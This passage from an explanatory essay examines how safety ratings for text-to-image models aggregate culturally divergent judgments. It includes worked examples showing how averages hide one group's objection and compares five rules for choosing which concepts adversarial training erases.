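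The resulting method is deliberately slow. Evaluators describe their background, agree on prompts, and write down what they expect before they see any pictures. They generate at least three pictures per model for each prompt, compare them with those expectations, and discuss their judgements with others from the same culture. Writing the expectations first should make it harder to invent a standard after seeing the pictures.

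Adversarial training needs thousands of quick judgments, which such discussions can't provide, but they could help to choose concepts and check a sample of an automatic judge's decisions. Some objections may never become usable targets, because a training program can't search for prompts that produce a feeling nobody can describe. One participant, for example, found all the generated pictures "kind of off" but couldn't explain why.

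Participants also wanted different protections. One suggested that models should refuse to show a small community that hasn't agreed to be depicted. Another, from Myanmar, was frustrated that none of the platforms he had tried could draw Rohingya people accurately. A blanket refusal might respect the first community's wishes but repeat the exclusion the second participant described.

### How an average hides an objection

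Suppose 30 people rate a picture from 0 to 4, six from each of five ethnic groups. The six in one group recognise an old slur and rate it 4. The other 24 see an ordinary scene and rate it 0. The average is

$$\frac{6\times 4+24\times 0}{30}=0.8$$

If pictures with an average rating above 2 count as harmful, this one counts as safe at 0.8, even though everyone in one group gave it the highest possible rating. A second picture that 24 people rate 1 and six rate 0 has the same average. We can't tell from the average whether a picture insults one group or is slightly unpleasant to most people.

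Real safety reviews often use only three to five ratings, which makes the problem worse. If a developer draws five of these 30 people at random, there is a 30% chance that the panel includes nobody from the offended group. The panel's average exceeds 2 only if at least three of the five belong to that group, which happens about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the group makes up a fifth of the raters. If it made up 5% of a large pool, 77% of panels of five would include none of its members.

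Because of this label, the developer doesn't try to erase the picture's meaning and may add a prompt that produces the picture to the retain set. If the retain set includes such a prompt, training actively preserves the model's ability to draw the insult.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Let $h_g$ be the average rating that group $g$ gives a picture, with 2 again as the cutoff. The table applies four rules to three invented pictures, assuming that the five groups are the same size and, for the third rule, that each lives in its own country.

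| Rule | Ratings 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | Ratings 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | Ratings 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase if every group objects | keep | keep | erase |
| Erase if the overall average is above 2 | keep | erase | erase |
| Follow each country's rating | erase in one country | erase in three | erase in all |
| Erase if any group objects | erase | erase | erase |

The fifth option, user settings, gives no fixed answer because each person chooses.

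A single global minimum removes only images that every group rejects ($\min_g h_g>2$). Sexual images of children are the clearest candidate. A short list does less damage to neighbouring concepts and imposes few of one culture's taboos on another. It also suits published weights, because the developer can't know where people will run them. But it leaves out every insult that depends on local knowledge, and any group can keep a picture off the list by not objecting to it, even if that group is using the picture to insult another. Training would have few erasure targets and would treat locally offensive pictures as ordinary content to preserve.

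Country-specific rules can follow laws passed by elected legislators, who have a better claim to set such limits than a company's panel of raters. Germany, for instance, bans the symbols of certain organisations, and Indian law covers specific caste insults. But countries contain several cultures, and images cross borders, which weakens Grok's country-specific limits. A government can also declare criticism of itself harmful. Jang and colleagues could exclude dissent from their benchmark, but a company that follows local law may not have that choice.

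Following each country's rules would require a different target, and so a different version of the model, wherever the law differs. With methods that train only the text encoder, a service could keep one denoiser and switch encoders by user location. This wouldn't work for published weights, because users could download the most permissive version. Specialisation may also have a drawback. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the judges for the three Asian and Middle Eastern regions scored European and North American prompts 0.19 points lower on average than the culture-blind judge did.

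A majority vote or an average works best when disagreement is mostly error. If one rater mistakes a distorted face for an injury, the others outvote that mistake. Both methods are also easy to explain and give every rater the same influence. But they can hide an objection, as in the worked example, and the verdict depends on who is on the panel. Voting before training turns the ratings into a single label, so the training target is either −0.4 or 0.8 and the dissent is lost. Training on each person's rating keeps the dissent but produces the in-between targets described earlier, which may satisfy neither side.

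A developer could instead protect the most affected group by acting on the highest group rating, $\max_g h_g$. People who have lived with an insult are more likely to recognise it, and they bear the cost if the model keeps drawing it. However, a maximum is very sensitive to error. Suppose a harmless picture gets one rating from each of DIVE's 30 groups, and each rater has a 5% chance of giving it a high rating by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is

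$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

so the rule would remove most harmless pictures. The developer would need many raters per group, and the study had about one per group for each picture.

More raters wouldn't help if two groups want opposite things. A picture of a same-sex couple may offend some religious viewers, while a model that refuses to draw it excludes gay people. Someone still has to decide which group is more affected, and the analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that it isn't always the group in the picture. This rule would add many concepts to the erasure list and shrink the retain set, so it would probably cause the most over-refusal.

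The case for user settings is strongest for pictures that only the user will see. One person may want to avoid blood while another is illustrating a medical textbook, and neither needs to impose a preference on the other. DIVE's question about harm to the rater roughly measures the preference that such a setting should follow. But a person who wants to humiliate somebody will choose the permissive setting, and the victim has no say in it. To offer the choice, the developer must leave the model able to generate the content and restrict it with a filter or by steering each generation. Adversarial training would then apply only to content that no user may unlock, and the developer would need one of the other four rules to decide what that content is.
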